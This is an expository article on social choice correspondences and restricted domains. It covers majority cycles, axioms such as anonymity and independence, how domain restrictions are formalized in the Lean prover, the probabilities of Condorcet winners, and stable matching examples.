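# Social choice correspondences on restricted domains and the universal-domain requirement

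## Voters, rankings and the majority cycle

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can reach a collective decision from its members' preferences. The group may be an electorate, a committee or a whole society, and the options may be candidates, budgets or laws. A social choice correspondence is a method that takes every voter's ranking of the options and returns a winner, or several if there is a tie. Its domain is the set of combinations of rankings for which it returns an answer. Universal domain is the requirement that it return an answer for every logically possible combination.

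The Frenchmen Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet worked on the problem in the 1780s, and the field still uses ideas named after them. The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the problem its modern form in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). Earlier writers had studied the properties of particular voting methods. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) recounts, Arrow instead began with properties that a method ought to have, including universal domain, and looked for the methods that have them.

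### Rankings and profiles

Alternatives are the options a group chooses among. A ranking is one voter's ordering of all the alternatives from best to worst, without ties. Three alternatives a, b and c have six rankings: abc, acb, bac, bca, cab and cba, where abc puts a first and c last. There are *m*! rankings of *m* alternatives, because there are *m* choices for first place, *m* − 1 for second place, and so on.

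A profile is a list with one ranking for each voter. Each of *n* voters may hold any of the *m*! rankings of *m* alternatives, so there are (*m*!)ⁿ possible profiles. With three voters, there are 6³ = 216 profiles for three alternatives and 24³ = 13,824 for four. With five voters and five alternatives, there are almost 25 billion. Arrow also let voters be indifferent between alternatives, which allows 13 orderings of three alternatives and so 13³ = 2,197 profiles for three voters.

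Only one of these profiles is the true one on any given occasion. The others matter because a group normally chooses its voting method before anyone knows how the members will rank the alternatives, so the method has to cover more than one profile.

### Three kinds of rule

A social choice correspondence is a function that gives each profile in its domain a non-empty set of winning alternatives. In *Voting Theory in the Lean Theorem Prover*, Holliday, Norman and Pacuit (2021) treat the members of this set as tied for first place. A resolute rule is a correspondence that always returns exactly one winner. A social welfare function gives each profile in its domain a social ordering of all the alternatives, from best to worst, with ties allowed.

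Many writers use "social choice function" only for resolute rules, but Endriss (2014), in *Voting Theory*, uses it for rules that may return several winners. Endriss also gives a useful practice profile, in which nine people must agree on a drink. Their rankings are as follows.

| Group | Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutchmen | 4 | milk | beer | wine |
| Frenchmen | 3 | wine | beer | milk |
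| Germans | 2 | beer | wine | milk |

Under the plurality rule, each voter gives one point to their top-ranked alternative, and the alternative with the most points wins. Milk has four points, wine three and beer two, so milk wins. Under the Borda rule with three alternatives, each voter gives two points to the first, one to the second and none to the third. Beer gets 4 points from the Germans, 3 from the Frenchmen and 4 from the Dutchmen, so it wins with 11. Wine has 2 + 6 + 0 = 8, and milk has 0 + 0 + 8 = 8.

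Plurality with a runoff gives a third result. The two alternatives with the most first places go into a second round, so beer drops out. The two Germans then vote for wine, which beats milk by five votes to four. The same nine rankings therefore yield milk, beer or wine, depending on the rule.

The Borda scores also rank the alternatives, with beer first and wine and milk tied for second, so they define a social welfare function. Choosing only the top-ranked alternatives gives a correspondence. A resolute rule also needs a way to break ties for first place, such as a fixed list of the alternatives in which the tied alternative listed earliest wins.

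### The majority relation and its cycle

Condorcet compared the alternatives two at a time. One alternative beats another if more voters rank it above the other than below it, and the majority relation consists of all these pairwise results. Among the nine drinkers, beer beats wine six to three and milk five to four, and wine beats milk five to four. The majority relation therefore ranks beer first, wine second and milk third, the reverse of the order by plurality points.

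An alternative that beats every other one in pairwise majority votes is a Condorcet winner. Beer is the Condorcet winner here. No profile can have two, since each would have to beat the other. With an even number of voters, pairs can tie, so Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, distinguish a strong Condorcet winner, which beats all the others, from a weak one, which beats or ties with each of them. If there are two voters, and one ranks a above b while the other ranks b above a, both alternatives are weak Condorcet winners and neither is strong. Without a qualifier, the term usually means the strong kind.

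Now take three voters and three alternatives, with these rankings:

- Voter 1: abc
- Voter 2: bca
- Voter 3: cab

Voters 1 and 3 rank a above b, voters 1 and 2 rank b above c, and voters 2 and 3 rank c above a. So a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by two to one. The majority relation is therefore not transitive, and the cycle it forms is called the majority cycle, Condorcet's paradox or the paradox of voting.

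Each of the three voters has a transitive ranking, so a voter who puts a above b and b above c also puts a above c. The three majorities form a cycle because each consists of a different pair of voters. The group therefore has no Condorcet winner, and whichever alternative it picks, two of the three voters prefer the same other alternative.

This profile is one of 12, out of 216, that contain a majority cycle. The other 204 have a Condorcet winner. For a to beat b, b to beat c and c to beat a, each result needs the support of at least two of the three voters, which makes at least six supporting votes in total. No ranking can agree with all three results, since a ranking cannot go in a circle, so each voter supports at most two. Every voter must therefore support exactly two results, and each result must have exactly one dissenter. The only rankings that agree with exactly two of the results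 are abc, bca and cab. Each dissents from a different result, so the three voters must hold one each, which can happen in six ways. The opposite cycle, from the rankings acb, cba and bac, accounts for the other six profiles.

With more than three alternatives, a cycle and a Condorcet winner can occur together. Suppose the three voters all rank a new alternative d first, so that their rankings become dabc, dbca and dcab. Then d is the Condorcet winner because everyone prefers it to every other alternative, but a majority still prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. The group has an obvious choice, which is enough for a social choice correspondence, but it has no majority ordering, which a social welfare function would need.

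### The properties of rules

Theorists judge rules by properties, which the literature calls axioms. Six of them come up again and again.

Anonymity means that the outcome stays the same when any two voters exchange rankings. An anonymous rule therefore depends only on how many voters hold each ranking, which reduces the 216 profiles of three voters and three alternatives to 56 tallies.

Neutrality means that if two alternatives trade places in every ranking, they also trade places in the outcome.

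Anonymity and neutrality, which seem like minimal requirements of fairness, are enough to determine the outcome at the majority cycle. If we rename a as b, b as c and c as a, the rankings abc, bca and cab become bca, cab and abc, which are the same three rankings held by different voters. By anonymity the set of winners stays the same, and by neutrality the winners are renamed along with the alternatives. So if a wins, b also wins, and then so does c. The same argument works starting from b or c. Any anonymous and neutral correspondence that returns any winners at this profile must therefore return all three alternatives, and no resolute rule with this profile in its domain can be both anonymous and neutral. This is why the subject includes ties, and why correspondences, which allow them, are its natural starting point.

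A correspondence has the Pareto property if it never selects an alternative that every voter ranks below the same other alternative. A social welfare function has the property if, whenever every voter ranks one alternative above another, the social ordering does too.

A social welfare function satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives if its ranking of any two alternatives depends only on how the voters rank those two. Majority comparison satisfies this trivially, because it uses only the voters' rankings of that pair. The Borda rule does not, as a simple example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Three voters have the rankings abcd, bacd and bacd. With three points for first place and none for last, b has 8 points and a has 7. If the first voter then moves b to the bottom and submits acdb, b drops to 6 points and a wins with 7, although no voter has changed their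 relative ranking of a and b.

A voter is a dictator if, at every profile, the social ordering ranks alternative x above alternative y whenever that voter strictly prefers x to y. Non-dictatorship means that no voter is a dictator. For a resolute rule, a dictator is instead a voter whose favourite always wins.

Strategy-proofness means that no voter can gain by reporting a false ranking. The Borda rule in the example also violates this condition. If the first voter's true ranking is abcd, an honest report elects b, but falsely ranking b last elects a, the voter's true favourite. Borda reportedly replied to this complaint that his scheme was meant for honest people.

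The name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" also belongs to a condition that the mathematician John Nash used in a 1950 theory of bargaining. Arrow's condition compares the social rankings of one pair of alternatives at two different profiles, while the set of alternatives stays fixed. Nash's condition requires the winners to stay the same when a losing alternative is removed from the menu, the set of alternatives available for choice, and the voters' opinions of the rest don't change.

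Arrow helped create the confusion between the two conditions. To motivate the independence condition, Arrow described an election in which one candidate dies after the vote, and argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on anyone's opinion of the dead candidate. On the natural reading, the set of candidates changes but the voters' rankings do not, so the example illustrates Nash's condition better than Arrow's. The philosopher Bengt Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had mistaken one condition for the other, though Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman later defended Arrow.

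Arrow's example against the Borda rule has the same feature. Suppose two voters rank the options abcd and a third ranks them cdab. The scores are 7 for a, 5 for c, 4 for b and 2 for d, so a wins. If we remove b, a loser, and recount with two points for first place, a and c tie for the win with 4 points each. The Borda rule thus fails Nash's condition as well as Arrow's, but these are separate failures. Both conditions can be stated for the same rule only if it covers every menu as well as every profile. Salles (2023), in *The possibility of generalized social choice functions*, built a framework of this kind and found that neither condition implies the other.

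### Which profiles count

Pairwise majority voting is anonymous, neutral and independent of irrelevant alternatives, and it respects unanimous preferences. With three voters and three alternatives, however, it produces a cycle instead of an ordering at 12 of the 216 profiles. The Borda rule produces an ordering at all 216 but violates independence. By Arrow's theorem, when there are three or more alternatives, no social welfare function defined for every profile satisfies all three of the Pareto property, independence and non-dictatorship.

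The words "for every profile" are important there. With three voters and three alternatives, majority voting orders the alternatives at 204 profiles and produces a cycle at the other 12. If a committee of three could be certain that its members would never hold the rankings that produce a cycle, it would have no reason to look for another rule. The choice of rule therefore depends on whether the committee may exclude those 12 profiles, and on what grounds.

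## Defining a correspondence on a restricted set of profiles

A committee that excludes some profiles needs a rule that selects alternatives only at the others. There are two ways to define such a rule, and Holliday and colleagues described both while building a voting theory library for a proof checker.

Let D be a set of profiles. Under the partial definition, a correspondence with domain D is a function F that gives each profile P in D a non-empty set F(P) of alternatives. F has no value at a profile outside D, so the group needs a decision only at the profiles in D. Le Breton and Weymark (2002) define social welfare functions in the same way in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*.

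Under the empty-set definition, a correspondence is a function that assigns every profile a set of alternatives, possibly the empty set. Its domain is the set of profiles where the output is not empty, so the correspondence satisfies universal domain if it never returns the empty set.

A rule on D extends to all profiles by returning the empty set at every profile outside D. Conversely, a rule that sometimes returns the empty set can be restricted to the profiles where it does not. Each conversion reverses the other, because a correspondence must name at least one winner, which leaves the empty set free to mean "no answer".

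A correspondence that returns the empty set gives no answer, which is different from returning all the alternatives as tied. Holliday and colleagues define a Condorcet correspondence that returns the Condorcet winner if there is one and all the alternatives if there is none, so it satisfies universal domain. Without the second clause, the rule returns the empty set at a majority cycle, and its domain shrinks to the Condorcet-winner domain, the set of all profiles that have a Condorcet winner. Elkind and colleagues write this restricted rule in the partial form, as a function on the Condorcet-winner domain, and call it the Condorcet rule.

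For a rule that returns a strict social preference, the empty relation cannot mark a profile as outside the domain, because it already means that no alternative is above any other. Holliday and colleagues instead use the relation that puts every alternative above every alternative, including itself, which no sensible strict preference does.

### Why a proof checker favours the empty set

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions and proofs, and its software checks every step. According to *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (2026), every function in Lean is total, so it returns a value for every input of its type. A function that has a meaning for only some of those inputs must still return a value for the rest, which Lean users call a junk value.

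Lean still allows the partial definition, since a user can create a type that contains only the profiles in D. But the user then has to supply a proof that a profile belongs to D every time they apply the rule to it. Manthe (2025) compares the two methods in *A formalization of Borel determinacy in Lean*, which formalizes a theorem about infinite games. A restricted domain keeps the proof of membership attached to the expression, so Lean can carry it along when the user replaces one term by an equal one. A total function has a simpler type, which works better with Lean's standard lemmas and rewriting tools, and the user can pass it to general operations such as limits and integrals. Lean's main library, mathlib, mostly uses total functions, but Manthe chose restricted domains and thinks mathlib's convention may be a disadvantage.

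Junk values can also mislead. One of mathlib's functions gives the dimension of a vector space as a natural number, and it returns 0 for every infinite-dimensional space. If a lemma uses this function to assume that one space has a smaller dimension than another, the assumption is false whenever the second space is infinite-dimensional, and the formal lemma misses a case that its author meant to include. This problem arises because 0 is also a genuine dimension. The empty set is never a genuine output of a correspondence, so a function that returns it outside the domain still determines the domain.

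Holliday and colleagues used Split Cycle as their test case. This voting method compares the sizes of majorities and therefore needs a finite number of voters. In their code, one alternative defeats another if a certain comparison holds for every proof that the set of voters is finite. If there are infinitely many voters, no such proof exists, so the condition is vacuously true and every alternative defeats every other. Since every alternative is defeated, the method returns the empty set, which excludes the profile from the domain without a separate rule.

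Both definitions extend to elections of different sizes, which is needed for axioms that compare elections with different voters or candidates. For example, positive involvement requires that if x wins and a new voter who ranks x first joins, x still wins. Holliday and colleagues define a variable-election correspondence as a function that takes any set of voters and any set of candidates and returns a correspondence for them. Its domain consists of the profiles, of all sizes, at which that correspondence selects at least one candidate. In the partial version, D contains profiles of different sizes, and F(P) must be a non-empty subset of the candidates in P.

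Holliday and colleagues require these rules to give an answer only when the sets of voters and candidates are finite and non-empty. Outside these cases, even simple rules can fail to give one. For example, if a single voter ranks infinitely many candidates so that each is worse than the next, there is no best candidate to choose.

### What counts as a profile

Universal domain requires an answer at every profile, so its strength depends on what counts as a profile. In the Lean library, a voter's preference can be any binary relation on the alternatives. Three alternatives form nine ordered pairs, including each alternative paired with itself, and each pair can be related or not, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible relations. Three voters then have 512³ = 134,217,728 profiles, compared with 216 if preferences must be rankings without ties and 2,197 if ties are allowed.

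Some of these relations are cyclic. For example, a voter may prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. If every voter has this preference, the Pareto property excludes all three alternatives, because everyone prefers another alternative to each of them. So no correspondence with the Pareto property can select an alternative at every profile of arbitrary relations, although many do so at every profile of rankings.

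Holliday and colleagues began their proofs about Split Cycle by assuming that voters hold rankings without ties. When they checked the proofs, they found that almost all of them required just that no voter prefers both x to y and y to x. Only the proof of the Pareto property also needed voters' preferences to be free of cycles.

Usage varies elsewhere in the literature too. Basile, Bhaskara Rao and Rao (2024), in *The character of non-manipulable collective choices between two alternatives*, use "universal domain" when voters may be indifferent and "strict universal domain" when they may not. Le Breton and Weymark also distinguish the two, and note that Arrow's theorem holds for both after small changes to the proof. Below, "all profiles" again means all profiles of rankings without ties.

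### Sets of profiles and sets of rankings

Much of the literature uses "domain" for the set of rankings a voter may hold. Here that set is called the voter's admissible set, and "domain" always means a set of profiles. A product domain consists of all profiles in which each voter's ranking belongs to their own admissible set. Le Breton and Weymark call such a domain Cartesian, and they call it common if all voters have the same admissible set.

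Not every domain is a product. Basile and colleagues define a property that amounts to a test of whether a domain is one. For any two profiles in the domain and any group of voters, we can build a new profile in which the group keeps its rankings from the first profile and everyone else keeps theirs from the second. A product domain always contains this new profile.

With finitely many voters, the converse also holds. Each admissible ranking occurs in some profile of the domain, so we can build any combination of admissible rankings by splicing in one voter's ranking at a time.

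With infinitely many voters, a set of profiles can be closed under splicing and still omit some combinations of preferences that the voters may individually hold. Basile and colleagues take one voter for each natural number and two possible preferences, and admit only the profiles in which finitely many voters hold the second preference. Splicing two such profiles always gives another admitted profile. Each voter may hold either preference, but the profile in which all of them hold the second is not admitted.

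Single-peaked rankings provide examples of both kinds of domain. Suppose a, b and c are low, medium and high tax rates, ordered along a line. A ranking is single-peaked on this line if options rank lower the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction. If the line is fixed in advance, each voter's admissible set consists of the single-peaked rankings on it, and the domain is a product.

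The other domain contains every profile that is single-peaked on some line. All voters in a profile share the same line, but the line may differ between profiles. This domain is not a product. The profile (abc, bca, bca) is single-peaked on the line a–b–c, and the profile (cab, cab, cab) is single-peaked on the line b–a–c. Taking the first two voters from the first profile and the third voter from the second gives (abc, bca, cab), which produces a majority cycle and is not single-peaked on any line. Both original profiles have a Condorcet winner, b and c respectively, so the same example shows that the Condorcet-winner domain is not a product either.

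Le Breton and Weymark draw the same distinction in a footnote, where they say that single-peakedness is best seen as a restriction on profiles if the alternatives have no natural order. The distinction also matters for strategic voting, because a voter's false report can produce a profile outside the domain when the domain is not a product of individual preference sets.

### Counting the case of three voters and three alternatives

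The sizes of these domains are easy to work out for three voters and three alternatives.

A single-peaked ranking on a fixed line must put one end of the line last, because otherwise the ranking would fall and then rise again along the line. Lackner and Lackner (2015), in *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences*, use this to count the single-peaked rankings for any number of alternatives. Last place can go to either end of the line, the place above it to either end of the remaining line, and so on up to first place, where only one alternative is left. With *m* alternatives, this gives 2ᵐ⁻¹ rankings. On the line a–b–c, the four single-peaked rankings are abc, bac, bca and cba, and the other two, acb and cab, put b last. Three voters can combine the four rankings into 4³ = 64 profiles.

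If the line can vary, three alternatives have three different lines, one for each choice of the middle alternative, since reversing a line changes nothing. A profile is therefore single-peaked on some line exactly when there is an alternative that no voter ranks last. With three voters, each line allows 64 profiles, which makes 192, but this counts a profile twice if everyone ranks the same alternative last. For example, if everyone ranks c last, the profile is single-peaked both on the line with a in the middle and on the line with b in the middle. There are 2³ = 8 such profiles for each of the three alternatives, so the number of different profiles is 192 − 24 = 168. For *n* voters, the same argument gives 3·4ⁿ − 3·2ⁿ, which agrees with the formula Lackner and Lackner prove.

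In each of the other 48 profiles, no two voters rank the same alternative last. These include all 12 profiles with a majority cycle, since each alternative is ranked last exactly once in such a profile.

Only those 12 profiles lack a Condorcet winner. The other 36 of the 48 have one, as do all 168 single-peaked profiles, so the Condorcet-winner domain has 168 + 36 = 204 profiles.

| Domain | Profiles | Share of 216 | Product domain? |
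|---|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked on the line a–b–c | 64 | 30% | yes |
| Single-peaked on some line | 168 | 78% | no |
| Has a Condorcet winner | 204 | 94% | no |
| All profiles | 216 | 100% | yes |

The profile abc, bca, acb is one of the 36 that have a Condorcet winner but are not single-peaked on any line. Two of the three voters put a first, so a is the Condorcet winner. Each alternative comes last once, so no line makes the profile single-peaked.

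The share of profiles that are single-peaked falls quickly as the number of alternatives grows. With three voters and four alternatives, there are 13,824 profiles. Of these, 8³ = 512 (4%) are single-peaked on a fixed line, and 4,992 (36%) are single-peaked on some line, according to Lackner and Lackner's formula for four alternatives. These shares are probabilities only if all profiles are equally likely, which is seldom true of real voters.

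### Hereditary domains

Elkind and colleagues call a domain hereditary if removing voters or alternatives from one of its profiles always gives another profile in the domain. A domain here includes profiles with different numbers of voters and alternatives. The domain of single-peaked profiles is hereditary, because the remaining rankings are still single-peaked on the same line after a voter is removed, and on a shorter line after an alternative is removed.

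Having a weak Condorcet winner, an alternative that beats or ties with every other, is not hereditary. The survey's counterexample has four voters, with rankings abc, abc, bca and cab. Alternative a beats b by three votes to one and ties with c at two each, so a is a weak Condorcet winner. If the first voter leaves, the remaining three form a majority cycle, so there is no longer a weak Condorcet winner.

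Removing an alternative can have a similar effect. In the earlier profile dabc, dbca, dcab, the Condorcet winner is d, and removing d leaves a majority cycle among a, b and c. A committee that relies on having a Condorcet winner should therefore consider absent members and withdrawn options, even if it is sure that the full profile has one.

Hereditary domains are also exactly the ones that a list of forbidden patterns can describe. Lackner and Lackner prove this for domains that do not depend on the names of the voters and alternatives. If a domain is hereditary, we can list every profile outside it as forbidden. No profile in the domain contains a forbidden one, because removing voters and alternatives would then lead out of the domain. Conversely, any domain described by such a list is hereditary, because removing voters or alternatives from a profile cannot create a new pattern.

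Some restricted sets of profiles can be defined by listing the patterns they forbid. The list may be infinite, but a short one is enough for the profiles that are single-peaked on some line. With three alternatives, the only forbidden pattern is three voters who each rank a different alternative last. For larger profiles, the list must also include one kind of pattern with two voters and four alternatives.

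### Restricting and extending a rule

Suppose F is a correspondence on D, and D′ is a smaller set of profiles inside D. The restriction of F to D′ selects the same winners as F at the profiles in D′ and selects none elsewhere. A rule G extends F if G selects the same winners as F wherever F selects any, and G may also select winners at other profiles. Under the empty-set definition, restricting a rule replaces some of its outputs with the empty set, and extending it replaces some of its empty outputs with nonempty sets.

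A rule has only one restriction to a given set of profiles, but it can have many extensions. With three voters and three alternatives, the Condorcet rule is undefined at the 12 profiles that produce a majority cycle. An extension can return any of the seven non-empty sets of alternatives at each of these, so the rule has 7¹² = 13,841,287,201 extensions to all 216 profiles. Only one of them is both anonymous and neutral, because an anonymous and neutral rule must return all three alternatives at a majority cycle. That extension is the Condorcet correspondence from the Lean library.

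Other axioms may leave more freedom. The Pareto correspondence returns every alternative that no other alternative beats unanimously. Kelly (2019), in *Characterization of the Pareto Social Choice Correspondence*, changes this correspondence's output at a single profile, the majority cycle abc, bca, cab, from all three alternatives to a alone. The new rule still has the Pareto property and satisfies balancedness, which requires the winners to stay the same if one voter swaps x with the y directly below it while another voter swaps y with the x directly below it. No two voters in the cycle have adjacent alternatives in opposite orders, so balancedness places no constraint between this profile and any other, and the output there can change without violating it.

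### Axioms hold relative to a domain

An axiom for a rule applies only to the profiles in the rule's domain D. In Le Breton and Weymark's definitions, the Pareto property applies to every profile in D, and independence of irrelevant alternatives applies to every pair of profiles in D. Such a condition is weaker on a smaller domain because there are fewer cases to check, so a rule that satisfies it on D also satisfies it on any subset of D.

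The Borda rule violates independence when voters may hold any ranking, but satisfies it when, for example, three voters are choosing among a, b and c and everyone is certain to rank c last. Only the rankings abc and bac are then admissible, which leaves 2³ = 8 profiles. Each voter gives one more point to whichever of a and b they prefer, so the Borda ordering of these two is the majority's, and c always comes last.

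An axiom can be easier to satisfy on a smaller domain, so a theorem that singles out one rule on a large domain may fail on a smaller one. Elkind and colleagues report a theorem by Campbell and Kelly that, with an odd number of voters, the Condorcet rule is the only resolute rule on the Condorcet-winner domain that is non-dictatorial and strategy-proof and lets every alternative win at some profile. On the smaller domain of profiles that are single-peaked on a fixed line, other rules also meet these conditions, such as the rule that elects the leftmost of the voters' favourites.

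Anonymity and neutrality also depend on the domain. The argument that they force a three-way tie at the majority cycle works only if the domain also contains profiles in which the same rankings belong to different voters. If the domain contains only the profile abc, bca, cab, a rule that elects a is anonymous and neutral, because there is no other profile to compare with this one.

How monotonicity applies depends on which definition of a correspondence we use. Monotonicity requires that if x wins and some voters move x up in their rankings, x still wins. Suppose we apply majority voting only to profiles that are single-peaked on the line a–b–c. At the profile (abc, cba, cba), the winner is c. If the first voter moves c up one place, their ranking becomes acb, which puts b last, so the new profile is outside the domain. Under the partial definition, monotonicity does not apply to this change.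 Under the empty-set definition, the rule returns the empty set at the new profile, so c no longer wins, and the rule violates monotonicity if the axiom still covers all profiles. To keep its original meaning, the axiom then needs an extra condition that the output at the new profile is not empty.

Non-dictatorship, by contrast, is harder to satisfy on a small domain. It requires that no voter prevail at every profile in D, and a smaller domain has fewer profiles at which a would-be dictator could lose. Le Breton and Weymark give an extreme case in which the alternatives are amounts of a single public good and everyone prefers more to less. Only one preference is then possible, so the Pareto property makes every voter a dictator.

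Because of this difference, enlarging a domain can first make Arrow's conditions compatible and then make them incompatible again. Suppose there are three voters and three alternatives, and the only profile is abc, abc, abc. The Pareto property forces the social ordering abc, so every voter counts as a dictator and no social welfare function meets all the conditions. If the domain is enlarged to all 64 profiles that are single-peaked on the line a–b–c, majority voting meets them all. It produces an ordering at each profile, has the Pareto property and satisfies independence, and no voter is a dictator, since two voters with the ranking cba outvote a third with abc. If the domain is enlarged again to all 216 profiles, Arrow's theorem applies and the conditions conflict.

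## Why some rules give no answer at some profiles

A group can decide to leave some profiles out of a rule's domain. Many rules also have unintended gaps, because they select winners by a condition that no alternative satisfies at some profiles.

### A test that every alternative fails

The Condorcet rule gives no answer when there is a majority cycle in which every alternative loses to another. Ties can also leave it without a winner, even when there is no cycle. With two voters, one alternative beats another only if both voters prefer it, so a Condorcet winner must come first in both rankings. With three alternatives, this happens at 12 of the 36 profiles, and the rule gives no answer at the other 24.

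An odd number of voters cannot tie, so with three alternatives the rule fails only at majority cycles. Embar and Zeilberger, in *Counting Condorcet*, found a fast way to count these profiles. Cycles occur at 12 of the 216 profiles (5.6%) for three voters, 540 of 7,776 (6.9%) for five and 21,000 of 279,936 (7.5%) for seven. The share reaches 8.73% for 199 voters and approaches 1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3), or about 8.77%, as the electorate grows. The French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud found this limit in 1952.

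These shares are also probabilities if each voter independently draws a ranking and all rankings are equally likely, an assumption called impartial culture. The limit can be calculated by giving each voter a score of +1 if they rank a above b and −1 otherwise, and a second score that compares a with c in the same way. The sums of these scores are the margins by which a beats b and c. A voter's two scores agree if a comes first or last, which happens in four of the six rankings, and disagree if a comes second, so their correlation is 4/6 − 2/6 = 1/3. With many voters, the two margins are approximately jointly normal with this correlation, and both are positive with probability 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/2π, or about 0.304. Each of the three alternatives has this chance of being the Condorcet winner, and at most one can win, so a winner exists with probability about 0.912.

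A Condorcet winner is less likely to exist when there are more alternatives, because it has to beat all the others. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020) collects the known probabilities that a Condorcet winner exists, which also give the chance that there is none.

| Alternatives | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No winner, 3 voters | 5.6% | 11.1% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 23.9% | 27.1% |
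| No winner, limit of many voters | 8.8% | 17.5% | 25.1% | 31.5% | 36.9% | 41.5% |

With ten alternatives and many voters, the chance that there is no Condorcet winner is 48.9%, and it approaches 100% as the number of alternatives grows. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner among a large number of alternatives*, determined how fast it does so for a fixed, odd number of voters. With three voters and a large number *m* of alternatives, the probability of a winner is roughly proportional to 1/√*m*, so quadrupling the number of alternatives roughly halves it. Pittel (2025), in *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner for uniformly random and independent voter preferences*, proved that the probability of a winner also tends to zero when the numbers of voters and alternatives both grow, provided that the number of voters grows much faster than the fourth power of the number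 of alternatives.

Having an even number of voters matters less as the electorate grows, because exact ties become rare. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025), in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, showed that with *n* voters, an alternative's chance of being the Condorcet winner differs from its limit by a term proportional to 1/√*n*, plus smaller terms. For a given number of alternatives, the coefficient of the 1/√*n* term depends only on whether *n* is odd or even.

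All these figures depend on the assumption that every ranking is equally likely, and small departures from it change them a great deal. In one of Embar and Zeilberger's examples, one of the six rankings has probability 3/8 and the others 1/8 each. The chance of a cycle is then 1.7% with 59 voters and 0.9% with 79, and it continues to fall toward zero because the majorities in a large electorate tend to match those implied by the probabilities, which form no cycle. If voters instead choose only among abc, bca and cab, with equal probability, the implied majorities do form a cycle, and the chance of one rises from 22% with three voters to 57% with nine and 86% with 23.

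For three alternatives, Tsetlin and colleagues proved that in the limit of many voters, equal likelihood produces more cycles than any other distribution without a built-in cycle. So 8.8% is the maximum for those distributions, and models with more realistic preferences usually give lower figures. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), Brandt and Seedig simulated 15 voters with spatial preferences, a common model in political science, and found a Condorcet winner 98% of the time with three alternatives and 59% with 50. How often cycles occur in real elections has to be determined empirically.

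### A missing structure

The median rule orders the voters' favourites along a common line and elects the middle one. If the number of voters is odd and the profile is single-peaked on the line, the median favourite is also the Condorcet winner. Everyone whose favourite is the median or lies to its left prefers the median to anything on its right, and these voters are a majority. The same argument covers the alternatives on its left. For example, with the rankings abc, bca and cba on the line a–b–c, the median favourite is b.

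The majority cycle abc, bca, cab is not single-peaked on any line. The three favourites are a, b and c, and the middle one is b on the line a–b–c, a on the line b–a–c and c on the line a–c–b. The "middle favourite" is therefore undefined here unless a line is specified. When a profile is single-peaked on several lines, the choice of line does not matter, because the median favourite on each is the Condorcet winner.

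The median rule can fail to give an answer even when majority voting has a clear result. With three voters and three alternatives, this happens at the 36 profiles, such as abc, bca, acb, that have a Condorcet winner but are not single-peaked on any ordering of the alternatives. To use the median rule, a group also has to find an ordering on which its profile is single-peaked. Elkind and colleagues describe an algorithm that takes time proportional to the size of a profile to test whether it is single-peaked.

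### A voter without a favourite

A dictatorship elects one particular voter's favourite, whatever the others want. It always gives an answer if there are finitely many alternatives and the dictator ranks them. But Campbell and Kelly (2003), in *A strategy-proofness characterization of majority rule*, also let voters hold cyclic preferences, partly because laboratory experiments had found intransitive ones. Suppose voter 1 prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, while voters 2 and 3 both rank a first. Voter 1 has no favourite, so the dictatorship of voter 1 gives no answer. The Condorcet rule still elects a, because voters 2 and 3 both prefer it to b and to c.

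If voters may hold cyclic preferences over three alternatives, each voter has eight possible preferences: six rankings and two cycles. Three voters then have 8³ = 512 profiles. The dictatorship of voter 1 gives an answer at 6 × 8 × 8 = 384 of them. The Condorcet rule also gives an answer at 384 profiles, but a different set. Because each voter's preference on one pair doesn't restrict their preferences on the other pairs, the eight possible majority relations are equally common, and two of them are cycles. If voters can hold only rankings, the Condorcet rule fails at 6% of profiles instead of 25%, because transitive voters make a transitive majority more likely.

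Infinitely many alternatives can cause the same problem without a cycle. If the alternatives are the whole numbers and the dictator always prefers a larger one, the dictator has a transitive ranking but no favourite.

### No equilibrium or stable outcome

Other rules select outcomes that nobody has reason to leave. In an exchange economy, people start with goods and trade them. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices and a distribution of the goods in which everyone has the best bundle they can afford. The correspondence that selects equilibrium distributions returns nothing if no such prices exist.

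Suppose three people each own a litre of red wine and a litre of white, and each cares only about the larger of their two quantities. If one wine is cheaper, everyone wants only that one, and the other goes unsold. If the prices are equal, each person wants two litres of a single colour. Total demand for red is then 0, 2, 4 or 6 litres, but the supply is 3 litres, so no prices balance supply and demand. Economists usually exclude such preferences by assuming convexity, which means roughly that people like a mixture of two bundles at least as much as the worse of the two.

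Similarly, a stable matching may not exist. In the stable roommates problem, which the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1962, an even number of people must share double rooms, and each person ranks all the others. A matching is stable if no two people would both rather share with each other than with their assigned roommates. *Small random instances of the stable roommates problem* (Mertens, 2015) gives an example with four people, here called Ann, Ben, Cat and Dan, in which no matching is stable. Ann prefers Cat to Ben, Ben prefers Ann to Cat, and Cat prefers Ben to Ann. All three put Dan last.

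Someone has to share with Dan. If Ann does, Ben and Cat share the other room. Ann prefers anyone to Dan, and Ben prefers Ann to Cat, so Ann and Ben would both rather share with each other. Similarly, if Ben shares with Dan, Ben and Cat would rather share with each other, and if Cat shares with Dan, Cat and Ann would rather share with each other. So none of the three possible matchings is stable.

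This is the majority cycle in another form. Let x, y and z be the matchings in which Dan's roommate is Ann, Ben and Cat respectively. Then Ann ranks the matchings yzx, Ben ranks them zxy, and Cat ranks them xyz.

With four people, each ranking the other three, there are 6⁴ = 1,296 profiles, and 48 of them (1 in 27) have no stable matching. The example accounts for all 48, since there are four choices for the person everyone else ranks last, two directions for the cycle among the other three, and six possible rankings by the person ranked last. Mertens calculated that the share without a stable matching rises to 12.4% for twelve people. Chin and Michelen (2026) proved in *The random stable roommates problem typically has no solution* that this share tends to 100% as the number of people grows, confirming a conjecture from 1989.

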